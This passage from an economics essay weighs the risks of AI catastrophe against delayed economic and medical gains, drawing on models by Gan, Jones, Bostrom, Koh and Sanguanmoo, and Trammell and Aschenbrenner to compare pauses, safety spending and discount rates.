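where m is the proportion of the remaining danger that a month's research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. Early on, A is large and w is tiny, so a pause pays easily. Late in the period, most of the danger has passed and the current model is itself very dangerous. In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, an extra month of research at the usual pace lowers the total risk until month 15.9 and raises it after that.

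Gan's basic scenario favours pausing first and Bostrom's favours pausing late. The difference depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. Gan tests both. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately, so starting early would add only three percentage points of risk.

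### What a slower laboratory would cost

Gan's main comparison is between full-speed development, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a policy he calls learn-then-replay, with an 8% chance. Under this policy, the laboratory stops improving its models for a year and puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late.

As the laboratory's compute grows, the research in the second stage takes a smaller share of it. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the laboratory has four times as much. It can then repeat its original research programme with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. But customers get nothing until month 30.

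Measured over five years, customers lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services. That looks small for two and a half years without service, but the services are worth much more later, when there is more compute and the models are better. Over the first two years alone, customers lose all of the value. Gan also finds a gentler version in which customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value and the risk is still 8%, but it requires safety research to be about 45% more productive than the harsher version does.

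None of these figures is estimated from data. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month limit on delay, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that stricter oversight could cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that oversight as a year's pause and infers from the drop in risk that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower, at 25% in one case and 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

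Whether to wait depends most on how productive safety research is. At 8.3% a month, research would remove almost two-thirds of the risk in a year, far more than the 7% needed to justify a wait in the worked example with a 20-year lag. If research were a tenth as productive, it would remove about 10% in a year. That would still justify waiting with a 20-year lag, but not with immediate gains, where the threshold is 18%. The lag could therefore change the decision if research removes between 7% and 18% of the risk in a year.

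Slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research didn't work. One rule Gan studies gives 25% of compute to safety research and 7.7% to research into stronger models, which lengthens the takeoff period to 30 months. If the safety research has no effect, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

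### Would firms notice a slower frontier?

In Gan's model, customers benefit from a better AI system in the month it arrives. In reality, most firms have yet to reorganise around the systems they already have, so the growth lost by slowing frontier development for a year could be much smaller than the services lost.

How much the lag reduces the loss from waiting depends on what causes the lag. If every new capability always takes ten years to spread, one that arrives a year late also spreads a year late, and the economy loses a year of the gain ten years from now. But firms may instead have a backlog of capabilities to adopt. If they spend the 2030s working through things that AI could already do in 2026, a year's pause at the frontier would only shorten that backlog. If the pause did not postpone the gains at all, waiting would be worthwhile in the worked example even if it did not reduce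 the risk, because it would still delay the danger.

The evidence so far suggests that slow adoption limits AI's economic gains more than model capability does. Developers with AI tools write far more code without releasing many more finished programs, and the share of organisations that report any profit from AI has stayed the same for a year. A stronger model in January would probably not have changed those figures by December.

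However, some firms were waiting for a better product. OpenAI reported that use of its agents by small European firms rose more than eightfold in five months after a new product appeared. If AI becomes able to do whole jobs without much help, firms could adopt it faster, and a pause would then delay the systems that shorten the lag. Suppose existing systems take ten years to produce economic gains and the next generation would take three. To be worthwhile, a year's pause on the next generation would then have to cut risk by 0.15 points instead of 0.11, which is still less than if the gains were immediate. There seems to be no direct measurement of how much growth would be lost by slowing frontier development, so a judgement has to rest on adoption data and guesses about future products.

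The lag also affects where compute for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from research into stronger models. Slowing that research delays both the better models and the compute that the laboratory frees up for customers when it finishes. Taking compute from research is still the better choice when finishing would raise the value of customers' services by less than 34%. Above that, the compute should come from customers. If firms need years to make use of the stronger models, the models' value to them at completion is probably lower than in Gan's baseline, which strengthens the case for taking the compute from research.

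His main paper includes a pause of this kind. For a year, the laboratory stops work on stronger models, moves the compute from that work to safety research and leaves customers' compute alone. This pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15% in his basic scenario. Customers keep the models they have but wait a year longer for every improvement. Firms cannot adopt improvements they have no access to, so this pause fits the timing argument better than learn-then-replay does.

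In the simplest pause the AI Futures Project proposes, customers get all the compute, which would help adoption more. But Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at only half its usual speed during the pause, because some of it comes from studying deployed models but the rest needs dedicated compute.

### Learning about the danger

The models so far assume that the planner knows the risk. In reality, people learn how dangerous a technology is as they go, and how they learn affects how fast they should go.

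In arguing for gradual adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about the harms only by using the technology. Under his assumption, a slow rollout also slows learning, which generally favours faster adoption.

Both could be right about different dangers. Use by millions of people will show whether chatbots give bad medical advice or banks come to depend on systems they can't check. It will show much less about whether an unreleased model would try to escape from a laboratory. Gans's argument therefore supports putting existing systems to use quickly, but it is a weak reason to build more powerful ones.

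Learning from use also works badly when the harm is rare and enormous, because the clearest evidence of danger would be the catastrophe itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Five years without a catastrophe would lower the chance that it is dangerous only to about 8%.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that knows more than its regulator about the harms of a technology it is developing. Each year without a disaster can make the company slightly more optimistic, enough for it to continue but not enough to justify continuing from society's point of view. A tax on development can fail badly in that situation. They find that the best guarantee comes from a fixed fee and a hard limit, with no extra charge for further development below the limit. A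 company that discovers something alarming then has no reason to ignore it, and one that is too optimistic has to stop at the limit.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from waiting. The company chooses how far to scale up at each date and cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harms or gain more from success. The regulator's best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level the technology may reach at each date and changes as evidence comes in.

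The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and the company may always go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a company that goes slower never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own plan would, because the company slows down to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. This is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

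In a version of the model near the end of that paper, people can make the technology safer as well as learn about it. A dangerous technology can become safe, but this happens more slowly the further it has already scaled up. A speed limit is still the best policy, and waiting has the added benefit of allowing time to make the technology safer. This version is close to the case for slowing the frontier, because it assumes that stronger systems are harder to make safe. Bostrom's safety windfall suggests the opposite, and there is little evidence to settle which is right.

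Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say what the speed limit should be. That depends on how much we learn from each year of waiting and how much we lose by it. We lose less when AI's economic benefits arrive after its risks.

### Spending money instead of time

Governments could also reduce the risk without waiting, by funding more safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

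That is what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely. How much to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, which Jones has to guess. His baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, at most half of which is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk. With these numbers, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years. His July 2025 slides report ten million simulations with a range of assumptions, in which the best share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them.

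Jones's baseline result of spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years looks too high on his own figures. That spending comes to about 1.6 years of GDP, but he values eliminating the removable half of the risk at only 0.6 years. The calculation seems to include the full effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety in the baseline, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's broader point still holds, since many experts put the risk well above that, but his percentages are not a reliable basis for deciding how much to spend.

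In the worked example with a 20-year lag, waiting a year costs 0.23 years of consumption, about the same as spending 2.3% of GDP for ten years. Under Jones's assumptions, which include a guess about effectiveness, spending that much on safety research would cut a 1% risk by about 0.07 percentage points. Waiting a year is therefore better value if it cuts the risk by more than that. If the gains were immediate, the same wait would cost as much as spending 5.9% of GDP for ten years. A lag in benefits makes waiting more attractive relative to safety research, because it lowers the cost of waiting but not the cost of the research.

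A pause and funding for safety research work better together, since a pause achieves little if nobody uses it for research, and money may achieve little if researchers have only a few months before the next model. In the slides, Jones also asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and use the revenue for safety research. The tax would probably also slow the development of frontier models a little.

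## Does discounting strengthen or weaken the argument?

A higher discount rate strengthens the timing argument because it makes a delay in the gains matter more. But it doesn't always make the planner more cautious, because it also lowers the present value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Which effect is larger depends on how late the gains arrive.

The discount rate cancels out of Jones's simple model, but it matters in his richer one. The table gives the largest one-time risk worth taking at γ = 2, using the earlier lag formula. Only the 4.9% figure is Jones's own.

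| Benefit lag (L) | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 4% | r = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 years | 3.2% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 10 years | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 40 years | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

With no lag, a less patient planner takes more risk. At a discount rate of 1%, the future without AI is worth 667 years of today's consumption, and an immediate boom adds 24 years. At 4%, the future is worth only 158 years and the boom adds 9.5. The higher rate reduces the value of the future by 76% but the value of the boom by only 61%, so the gamble looks better.

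Discounting reduces the gain from the boom relatively little because much of that gain comes early. Ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway, so the boom's advantage over ordinary growth is worth most about 20 years after the boom starts, and by year 100 it is worth a quarter as much. Being alive, by contrast, is worth at least six years of consumption in every year, however distant.

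A lag takes away that advantage. If the boom starts in year 20, its most valuable years come around year 40, and an impatient planner gives them little weight. A patient planner still values them, but also gives great weight to the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Both are therefore cautious, and with a 20-year lag the cutoff is close to 2% for any discount rate from 1% to 4%.

The planner accepts the most risk at a discount rate that depends on how long AI's economic gains lag behind its risks. That rate is about 4.8% with no lag, 2.6% with a 10-year lag, 1.9% with a 20-year lag and 1.3% with a 40-year lag. Raising the discount rate makes the planner accept more risk up to that rate and less beyond it. So the later the gains arrive, the more likely it is that heavier discounting makes the planner more cautious about AI.

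The effect of the lag itself always grows with the discount rate. A 20-year lag lowers the cutoff by 44% at r = 1%, 54% at 2%, 69% at 4% and 79% at 6%. People who discount heavily therefore have the most reason to care that the gains come late.

These results depend on the curvature of utility. With γ = 1.01, the cutoff without a lag falls steadily as the discount rate rises, from 47% at r = 1% to 17% at 6%. With a 20-year lag, it falls from 42% to 6%. Extra consumption hardly loses its value in this case, so the boom's lead keeps growing for centuries and a more patient planner accepts more risk.

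### What belongs in the rate

People discount the future for three reasons. They care less about welfare simply because it comes later, which is called pure impatience. They will probably be richer later, and they may not be alive to enjoy a later benefit. A calculation that counts any of these reasons twice will be wrong.

The discount rates that governments apply to money should include growth, but Jones's r should not, because his utility function already accounts for it. The usual formula for a money rate adds γ times the growth rate to the welfare rate, so with r = 2%, γ = 2 and growth of 2%, the money rate is 6%. Using 6% as r in the model would count growth twice and, with a 20-year lag, give a cutoff of 1.2% instead of 2.3%.

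A model can account for individual deaths in the discount rate or separately. Jones includes them in the rate because nothing else in his model without life extension depends on them. Bostrom calculates each person's chance of being alive separately, so he warns against including the chance of dying in the discount rate and counts only pure impatience there. If births and deaths balance, they cancel out in Jones's rate, and his whole 2% is impatience.

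The discount rate should include the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI, because they threaten the future whether or not anyone builds AI. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, a 20-year lag lowers the value of a gain by about 2%, which hardly affects the timing argument.

The risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't belong in the discount rate, r, because the model already counts it as the one-time risk. Suppose someone believes that AI brings a hazard of 2% a year and raises r from 2% to 4% to allow for it. This discounts the future without AI for a danger that only AI would bring. If the gains are immediate, the mistake raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 5.7%, so the added danger makes AI look more acceptable. With a 20-year lag, the same mistake lowers the cutoff from 2.3%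 to 1.8%.

If the danger continues year after year, the planner can add the hazard to the discount rate, but only for the future with AI. The higher rate already accounts for the lives and gains that a catastrophe would destroy, so the planner should not also subtract that risk separately.

A constant yearly rate also poorly describes a danger that people face once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if Stern's 0.1% a year never changed, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds plausible, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. According to the post, the arrival of superintelligence may instead be a one-time risk, so much of the danger may be over if superintelligence proves impossible or people survive its arrival.

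The post cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who gave equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01% would put the chance of surviving 5,000 years at about 31%, with almost all of that coming from the lower rate. Over 20 or 40 years the two rates give nearly the same chance of survival, so the dispute matters far more for the value of the distant future than for the loss from a benefit lag.

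### When the gain is a longer or better life

In Bostrom's timing model, discounting would be a reason to launch superintelligence later if the only benefit were longer lives. It could be a reason to launch sooner if superintelligence also made each year of life much better.

The table shows the difference through the wait before launch, in years, assuming a 50% risk today that falls by 10% a year. The same-quality column and most of the twice-as-good column are Bostrom's figures. The 9.2 and the last column come from applying his formula to cases he does not report.

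| Discount rate | Life after launch is longer but no better | Longer and twice as good | Longer and twice as good, but only 20 years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 13.0 |

Without discounting, a successful launch gives people an average of 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, or 35 times as many. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 are worth 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much discounted life, so people have less reason to accept a high risk to get it soon.

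But life improves at launch, so each year of waiting is a year without that improvement. This loss comes early, so discounting barely reduces it, and an impatient person minds it more than a patient one. It outweighs the other effect only if quality of life improves a lot. Once the improvement is large, further improvement makes only a limited difference, because the main concern is then to survive until the launch and through it.

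The last column assumes that people go on living and dying as they do now for 20 years after a safe launch. With that lag, higher discount rates again lengthen the wait if life becomes twice as good. If life becomes ten times as good, raising the rate from 0% to 5% still cuts the wait from 9.1 years to 4.4, compared with 2.4 if the better life starts immediately. So someone who uses impatience as an argument for speed has to believe that the improvement will either come soon or be very large.

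Even without a lag between the risks and the gains, a higher discount rate doesn't always favour launching AI sooner when it would improve quality of life. If the risk of catastrophe is 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model for a life twice as good rises from 21.9 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 31.4 years at 5%. When safety improves that slowly, the planner is mostly deciding whether launching is better than continuing ordinary life at all, and discounting reduces the value of the gains.

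### The paradox of doom

The discount rate may depend on how much danger people think they are in. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging extinction risk makes people more impatient, and therefore less willing to pay to prevent extinction.

The model leaves out every reason for discounting except death. People face a yearly chance *m* of dying individually and a yearly chance *M* that everyone dies. A purely selfish person does not care which of these kills them and discounts the future by roughly *m* + *M*. Someone who cares equally about each of their descendants discounts by roughly *m* + *M* − *b*, where *b* is the birth rate. If the population is steady, *b* equals *m*, so this person discounts by roughly *M*.

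Having children is a kind of insurance against one's own death, but nothing insures against the death of everyone. Growiec and Prettner also try an evolutionary version, in which the goal is the survival of a person's genes. Each child carries only half of those genes, so children are incomplete insurance, and a person's own risk of death still adds somewhat to impatience. In every version with an unknown extinction date, M adds to impatience in full.

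People's behaviour depends on what they believe M to be, since nobody can measure it. A person who starts to take extinction seriously will discount the future more, so projects whose benefits come slowly will seem less worthwhile, including projects that would make extinction less likely. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps to explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters from AI. They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a particular measure will work expect M to fall, so they may approve it and become more patient again.

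Suppose consumption stays constant, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and people discount the future at 2% a year for reasons other than extinction. Permanently cutting the yearly risk of extinction by a tenth is then worth 4.9 years of consumption if the risk is 0.5%, 7.9 if it is 2%, and 4.5 if it is 10%. A greater risk therefore makes prevention more valuable until the risk roughly equals the 2% discount rate, and less valuable after that. The paradox that greater danger can make prevention less valuable seems to apply mainly to people who expect a high risk to last indefinitely.

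The paradox, at least in this form, does not arise with a one-time risk. Removing a 2% risk of immediate extinction is worth twice as much as removing a 1% risk, because it is twice as likely to save the same future. But a second, unrelated danger does make prevention less valuable, since that danger may destroy the future being protected.

Believing in that kind of unrelated danger also changes the case for AI. People who think the world faces a 2% yearly hazard that AI would neither cause nor remove should raise r from 2% to 4%. As the first table shows, this makes an immediate boom more attractive but a boom 20 years later less attractive, because people would be running a large risk for gains that few of them may live to see.

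### A future without discounting

Some people think it is wrong to discount future welfare at all. *Against Discount Rates*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects to discounting in people's basic preferences, as distinct from discounting for inflation, for what money could earn elsewhere or for the chance of a catastrophe. The usual argument is that when a person suffers doesn't affect how bad the suffering is. Even a pure impatience rate of 1% a year makes one death today count as much as about 150 deaths 500 years from now, and few people would openly defend that.

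Without discounting, the loss from extinction is so large that speed hardly matters. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that if each of the roughly 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Taken alone, this loss seems an overwhelming reason to speed up technology, but the loss from extinction would be far larger.

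Nick Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the future's potential value and extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people now often use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction, although it originally referred to the loss from delay.

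Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting, but it could not survive much. If nearly all the value lies in the distant future, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay that loses up to 1% of that value. The longest such delay is ten years at a discount rate of 0.1% a year and six months at 2%.

People who reject pure impatience as a reason to discount the future still have to allow for the chance that humanity will die out for other reasons. *The Discount Rate Is Not Zero*, another forum post, sets the long-term rate equal to the rate of catastrophes and estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. The author uses this to argue that people give too much weight to preventing extinction compared with goals such as reducing poverty. Even so, 1% of 8,200 years is 82 years, so a future of that length would still justify waiting decades to lower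 the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

The lag hardly matters to a planner who barely discounts the future. A future that lasts thousands or billions of years makes the planner very cautious whether the gains from AI start in five years or in 50. In the model with γ = 2, a planner with a discount rate of 0.1% would accept a risk of 0.5% for an immediate boom and 0.4% for one that starts 20 years later. So people who care most about the distant future can accept the timing argument's conclusion without its second premise.

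However, a lower discount rate can also justify taking more risk. Jones shows that when AI's only benefit is higher consumption, lowering the effective rate from 2% to 0.55% cuts the acceptable risk for immediate infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The lower death rate brings the effective rate with AI down to 0.05%, so the future with AI counts for about 11 times as much as the future without it.

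That result comes partly from counting more people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster. In his simpler example without permanent growth, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population eventually doubles. A planner who does not discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this. Readers alarmed by that answer might object more to how the planner adds up welfare than to the lack of a discount rate.

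One argument for discounting welfare is that people do it. A review of experiments cited by Growiec and Prettner found an average rate of about 33% a year, with wide variation. Economists usually use about 5% in models of whole economies. These figures show how people behave, which does not settle how a government should treat people who are not yet born. People's impatience can also be self-defeating. Bostrom compares it to that of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Planners who discount that way could postpone a launch each time its date arrived, even if they still thought launching was right.

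A stronger argument is that planning without any discounting can break down. If the future has no end, its total value is infinite, and the planner can no longer compare infinite futures. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting because an action today could affect an infinite number of people. Even a rate slightly above zero leads to extreme advice. As the effective rate approaches zero in Jones's model, so does the risk worth taking, even for infinite consumption, unless AI lengthens lives. Such a planner would have to refuse almost any technology that carried a small risk of extinction, even if it made people richer.

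I think the survival part of the discount rate is justified and the case for a large rate of pure impatience is weak. But most of this dispute is about outcomes centuries away. For gains 20 years away, planners with discount rates of 1% and 4% would accept almost the same risk.

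## When is moving faster the better choice even if the gains come late?

Late gains justify taking less risk with AI, but faster development could still be the better choice if AI saves lives as well as raising incomes, if the world is already dangerous without AI, if waiting does not make AI safer, or if rivals will build it anyway. The delay in gains weakens some of these arguments far more than others.

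### If AI also saves lives

The cutoffs given so far from Jones's model are based only on consumption. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With an immediate boom, this raises the largest risk worth taking from 4.9% to 29% if γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ = 3.

Longer lives matter so much because, as Jones puts it, they come "in the same units" as extinction risk. With γ = 2, a year of ordinary American life gives 6 units of welfare, and unlimited consumption would raise that only to 7. Money can therefore make a year of life at most a sixth better, while medicine can add more years. Even if AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the cutoff would be 26%.

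The next table extends Jones's model to gains that arrive late, with γ = 2. People run the risk first, and L years later growth speeds up and the death rate halves. Only the 4.9% and 29% figures come from Jones.

| Benefit lag (L) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | The same, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 29% | 22% |
| 3 years | 4.4% | 28% | 20% |
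| 10 years | 3.3% | 25% | 16% |
| 20 years | 2.3% | 21% | 12% |
| 30 years | 1.5% | 17.5% | 9% |
| 40 years | 1.0% | 15% | 7% |

The lag still matters when the gains include longer lives, but much less. Each year of lag takes about 4% off the value of extra consumption and only about 2% off the value of longer lives, because people value extra consumption less as they get richer, but they don't value staying alive any less. A 20-year lag leaves a risk cutoff of 21%, above many published estimates.

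Smaller or less certain medical gains also have a large effect. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth after a 20-year delay, the cutoff would be 5.7%, higher than the cutoff for an immediate boom with no medical gains. If AI had a one-in-five chance of halving the death rate after 20 years, the cutoff would be 6.6%.

Waiting also becomes harder to justify if the AI will lower the death rate. With a 1% risk and a 20-year lag, a year's wait had to cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the AI will also halve the death rate after those 20 years, the wait has to cut the risk by about 0.44 points.

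These results depend on counting the extra people alive when lives get longer. If families had fewer children, so that the population followed its old path, the planner would see no benefit in longer lives, and the cutoff for an immediate boom would drop back to 4.9%. That seems wrong to anyone who thinks it matters to a person whether she dies at 80 or 160.

The last column avoids the problem by counting only people alive today. It assumes that births and deaths now balance, so Jones's 2% discount rate reflects only impatience. Once their own chance of dying is included, today's people discount the future at 3% a year. Their gain shrinks faster with the lag because some of them die while they wait. A 20-year lag lowers their cutoff from 22% to 12%, which is still five times the cutoff for consumption alone.

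### How soon could medicine improve?

The cutoff depends most on when treatments reach patients. If the death rate halved after 10 years and growth sped up after 20, the cutoff would be 24%, almost the same as if both happened after 10 years.

Clinical trials might not take long for a treatment that halved the risk of death. Suppose a trial follows 20,000 people, of whom 1% would normally die each year, and gives half of them the treatment. After a year, about 100 people have died without the treatment and 50 with it, which is very unlikely to be chance. A trial of the same size would need seven or eight years to confirm a treatment that cut deaths by a tenth, and modest improvements like that are more likely at first.

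Finding such a treatment is harder than testing it. Heart disease and cancer cause about two in five American deaths, so curing both would cut the death rate by less than half, and the survivors would later die of something else. Doctors would need many successful treatments, and factories and health systems would have to deliver them to nearly everyone. Dario Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, the medical lag would be perhaps ten years, including manufacture and treatment. Without progress that fast, 20 or 30 years seems more plausible.

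The medical argument supports faster frontier development only if medical progress depends on stronger models. If laboratories and hospitals could get many of the gains by making better use of the models they have, they need faster adoption, which does not require building a more dangerous system. But if only superintelligence could slow ageing, achieving that would require building it.

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could do this, which leads to the most extreme figure in the debate. He compares launching superintelligence with bypass surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal. With his figures of 40 more years of life for people today and about 1,400 after a successful launch, launching raises life expectancy if

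(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

A lag alone hardly changes the 97% cutoff. If deaths stayed at today's rate for 20 years after a safe launch, about 60% of people alive today would live to see the improvement, and the cutoff would be about 95%. Discounting the future by 3% a year matters more, lowering the cutoff to 44% without a lag and 21% with a 20-year lag. The 97% therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

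The answer also depends on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's cutoff would be 33% even without discounting, and a 20-year lag would lower it to about 23%.

The 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, they accept much less risk, about 19% if the danger falls by a tenth each year. So the 97% is an argument against a permanent ban, but it gives little guidance on whether to launch this year or in five years. The surgery comparison also leaves out people who have not been born, although they too would lose everything if a launch failed.

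### If standing still is dangerous

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could cause a catastrophe even if nobody built another AI system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can then make people safer, because they spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Their basic model writes cumulative risk as

H = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The integral adds up the hazard at every level, weighted by the time spent there.

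Suppose people have to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year before they reach a safer one. If the stage lasts 40 years, the cumulative risk is about 8%. Moving twice as fast shortens it to 20 years and reduces the risk to about 4%. If progress stopped partway through, the annual risk would continue indefinitely, and the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 350 years and keep rising.

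Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard would probably be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion is about whether a catastrophe ever happens. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, moving faster lowers the total risk. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. But people may also care about when a catastrophe happens. Suppose the risk today is 0.1% a year and a dangerous period of 20 years at 1% a year lies ahead, with safety afterwards. Entering that period now rather than in 20 years lowers the total risk from 19.7% to 18.1%, but raises the chance of a catastrophe within the next 20 years from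 2% to 18%. They accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

In the second version of the model, the hazard falls because people choose more safety as they get richer. Technology sets how much they could consume, and they may give up some of that to lower the hazard, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics.

Suppose that doubling technology doubles the hazard, and that halving consumption at a given level of technology cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubled and people gave up 29% of what they could then consume, the hazard would be no higher than before, and they would still consume 41% more. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and their lives are worth more in dollars, so they choose to give up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then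 falls, much as pollution has in many countries as they grew rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Expecting growth also makes people more careful in advance, because they have more to lose.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version of this idea. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, he considers it the best argument that the danger is temporary, but says it ties risk to consumption, when new technology probably drives the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands this criticism because it makes risk depend directly on technology.

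### What the lag does to the case for speed

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a new technology raises the hazard and potential consumption at the same time. If AI's danger starts immediately but the boom starts in 20 years, people have to face the danger with today's incomes, and the higher incomes that make them willing to spend more on safety come 20 years later. Expecting growth would still raise safety spending before the boom, since governments can plan for a richer future, but they would have to believe in the boom and act on that belief.

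Defences also spread slowly. Suppose faster development brings a dangerous capability ten years sooner, but defences against it come into use only five years sooner. People are then exposed for five years longer, which adds about one percentage point of risk at a hazard of 0.2% a year. Speeding up the frontier while adoption stays slow can therefore increase exposure, even if speeding up everything together would reduce it.

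Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies only when every technology speeds up by the same proportion. They note that helping vaccine research while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all research. Faster AI development also speeds up some technologies more than others, and whether it mainly helps attackers or defenders is an open question.

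They also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Let the yearly hazard be proportional to

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

where t is time in years and x stands for policies and tools that improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard shrinks quickly and the total risk for all time is only about 2%. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the total has no limit. A catastrophe is then certain, although it was unlikely on the slower path.

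Many kinds of protection seem to take a certain amount of time regardless of how fast AI advances. Governments negotiate treaties and train inspectors at roughly the speed of human institutions, and some safety research needs months of observing how a system behaves. But AI could speed up other kinds of protection, including other safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the case for moving faster is stronger if policy responds well to technology than if it follows a fixed schedule.

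Trammell and Aschenbrenner now claim, in the abstract of the December 2025 version, that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." Below that rate, they write, faster technology makes people both richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, quotes an important qualification that the safest speed may be finite if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once. In that case, faster growth increases the risk from experiments.

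Suppose a stretch of technology carries a state risk of 0.2 percentage points for each year people spend on it. It also carries a step risk of 2 points if they cross it in 20 years, 4 points in 10 years and 8 points in 5 years.

| Years taken | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 14 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
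| 10 | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 1 point | 8 points | 9 points |

People who expect to take 40 years should speed up, and people who expect to take 5 should slow down. The paper supports a case against slowing down when danger rises only if progress is currently slower than the safest speed, though 2PM reads it as a general argument. The paper shows that stopping permanently is a bad plan whenever existing technology carries some risk. It does not measure whether AI is developing too slowly or too quickly in 2026.

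### If waiting does not make AI safer

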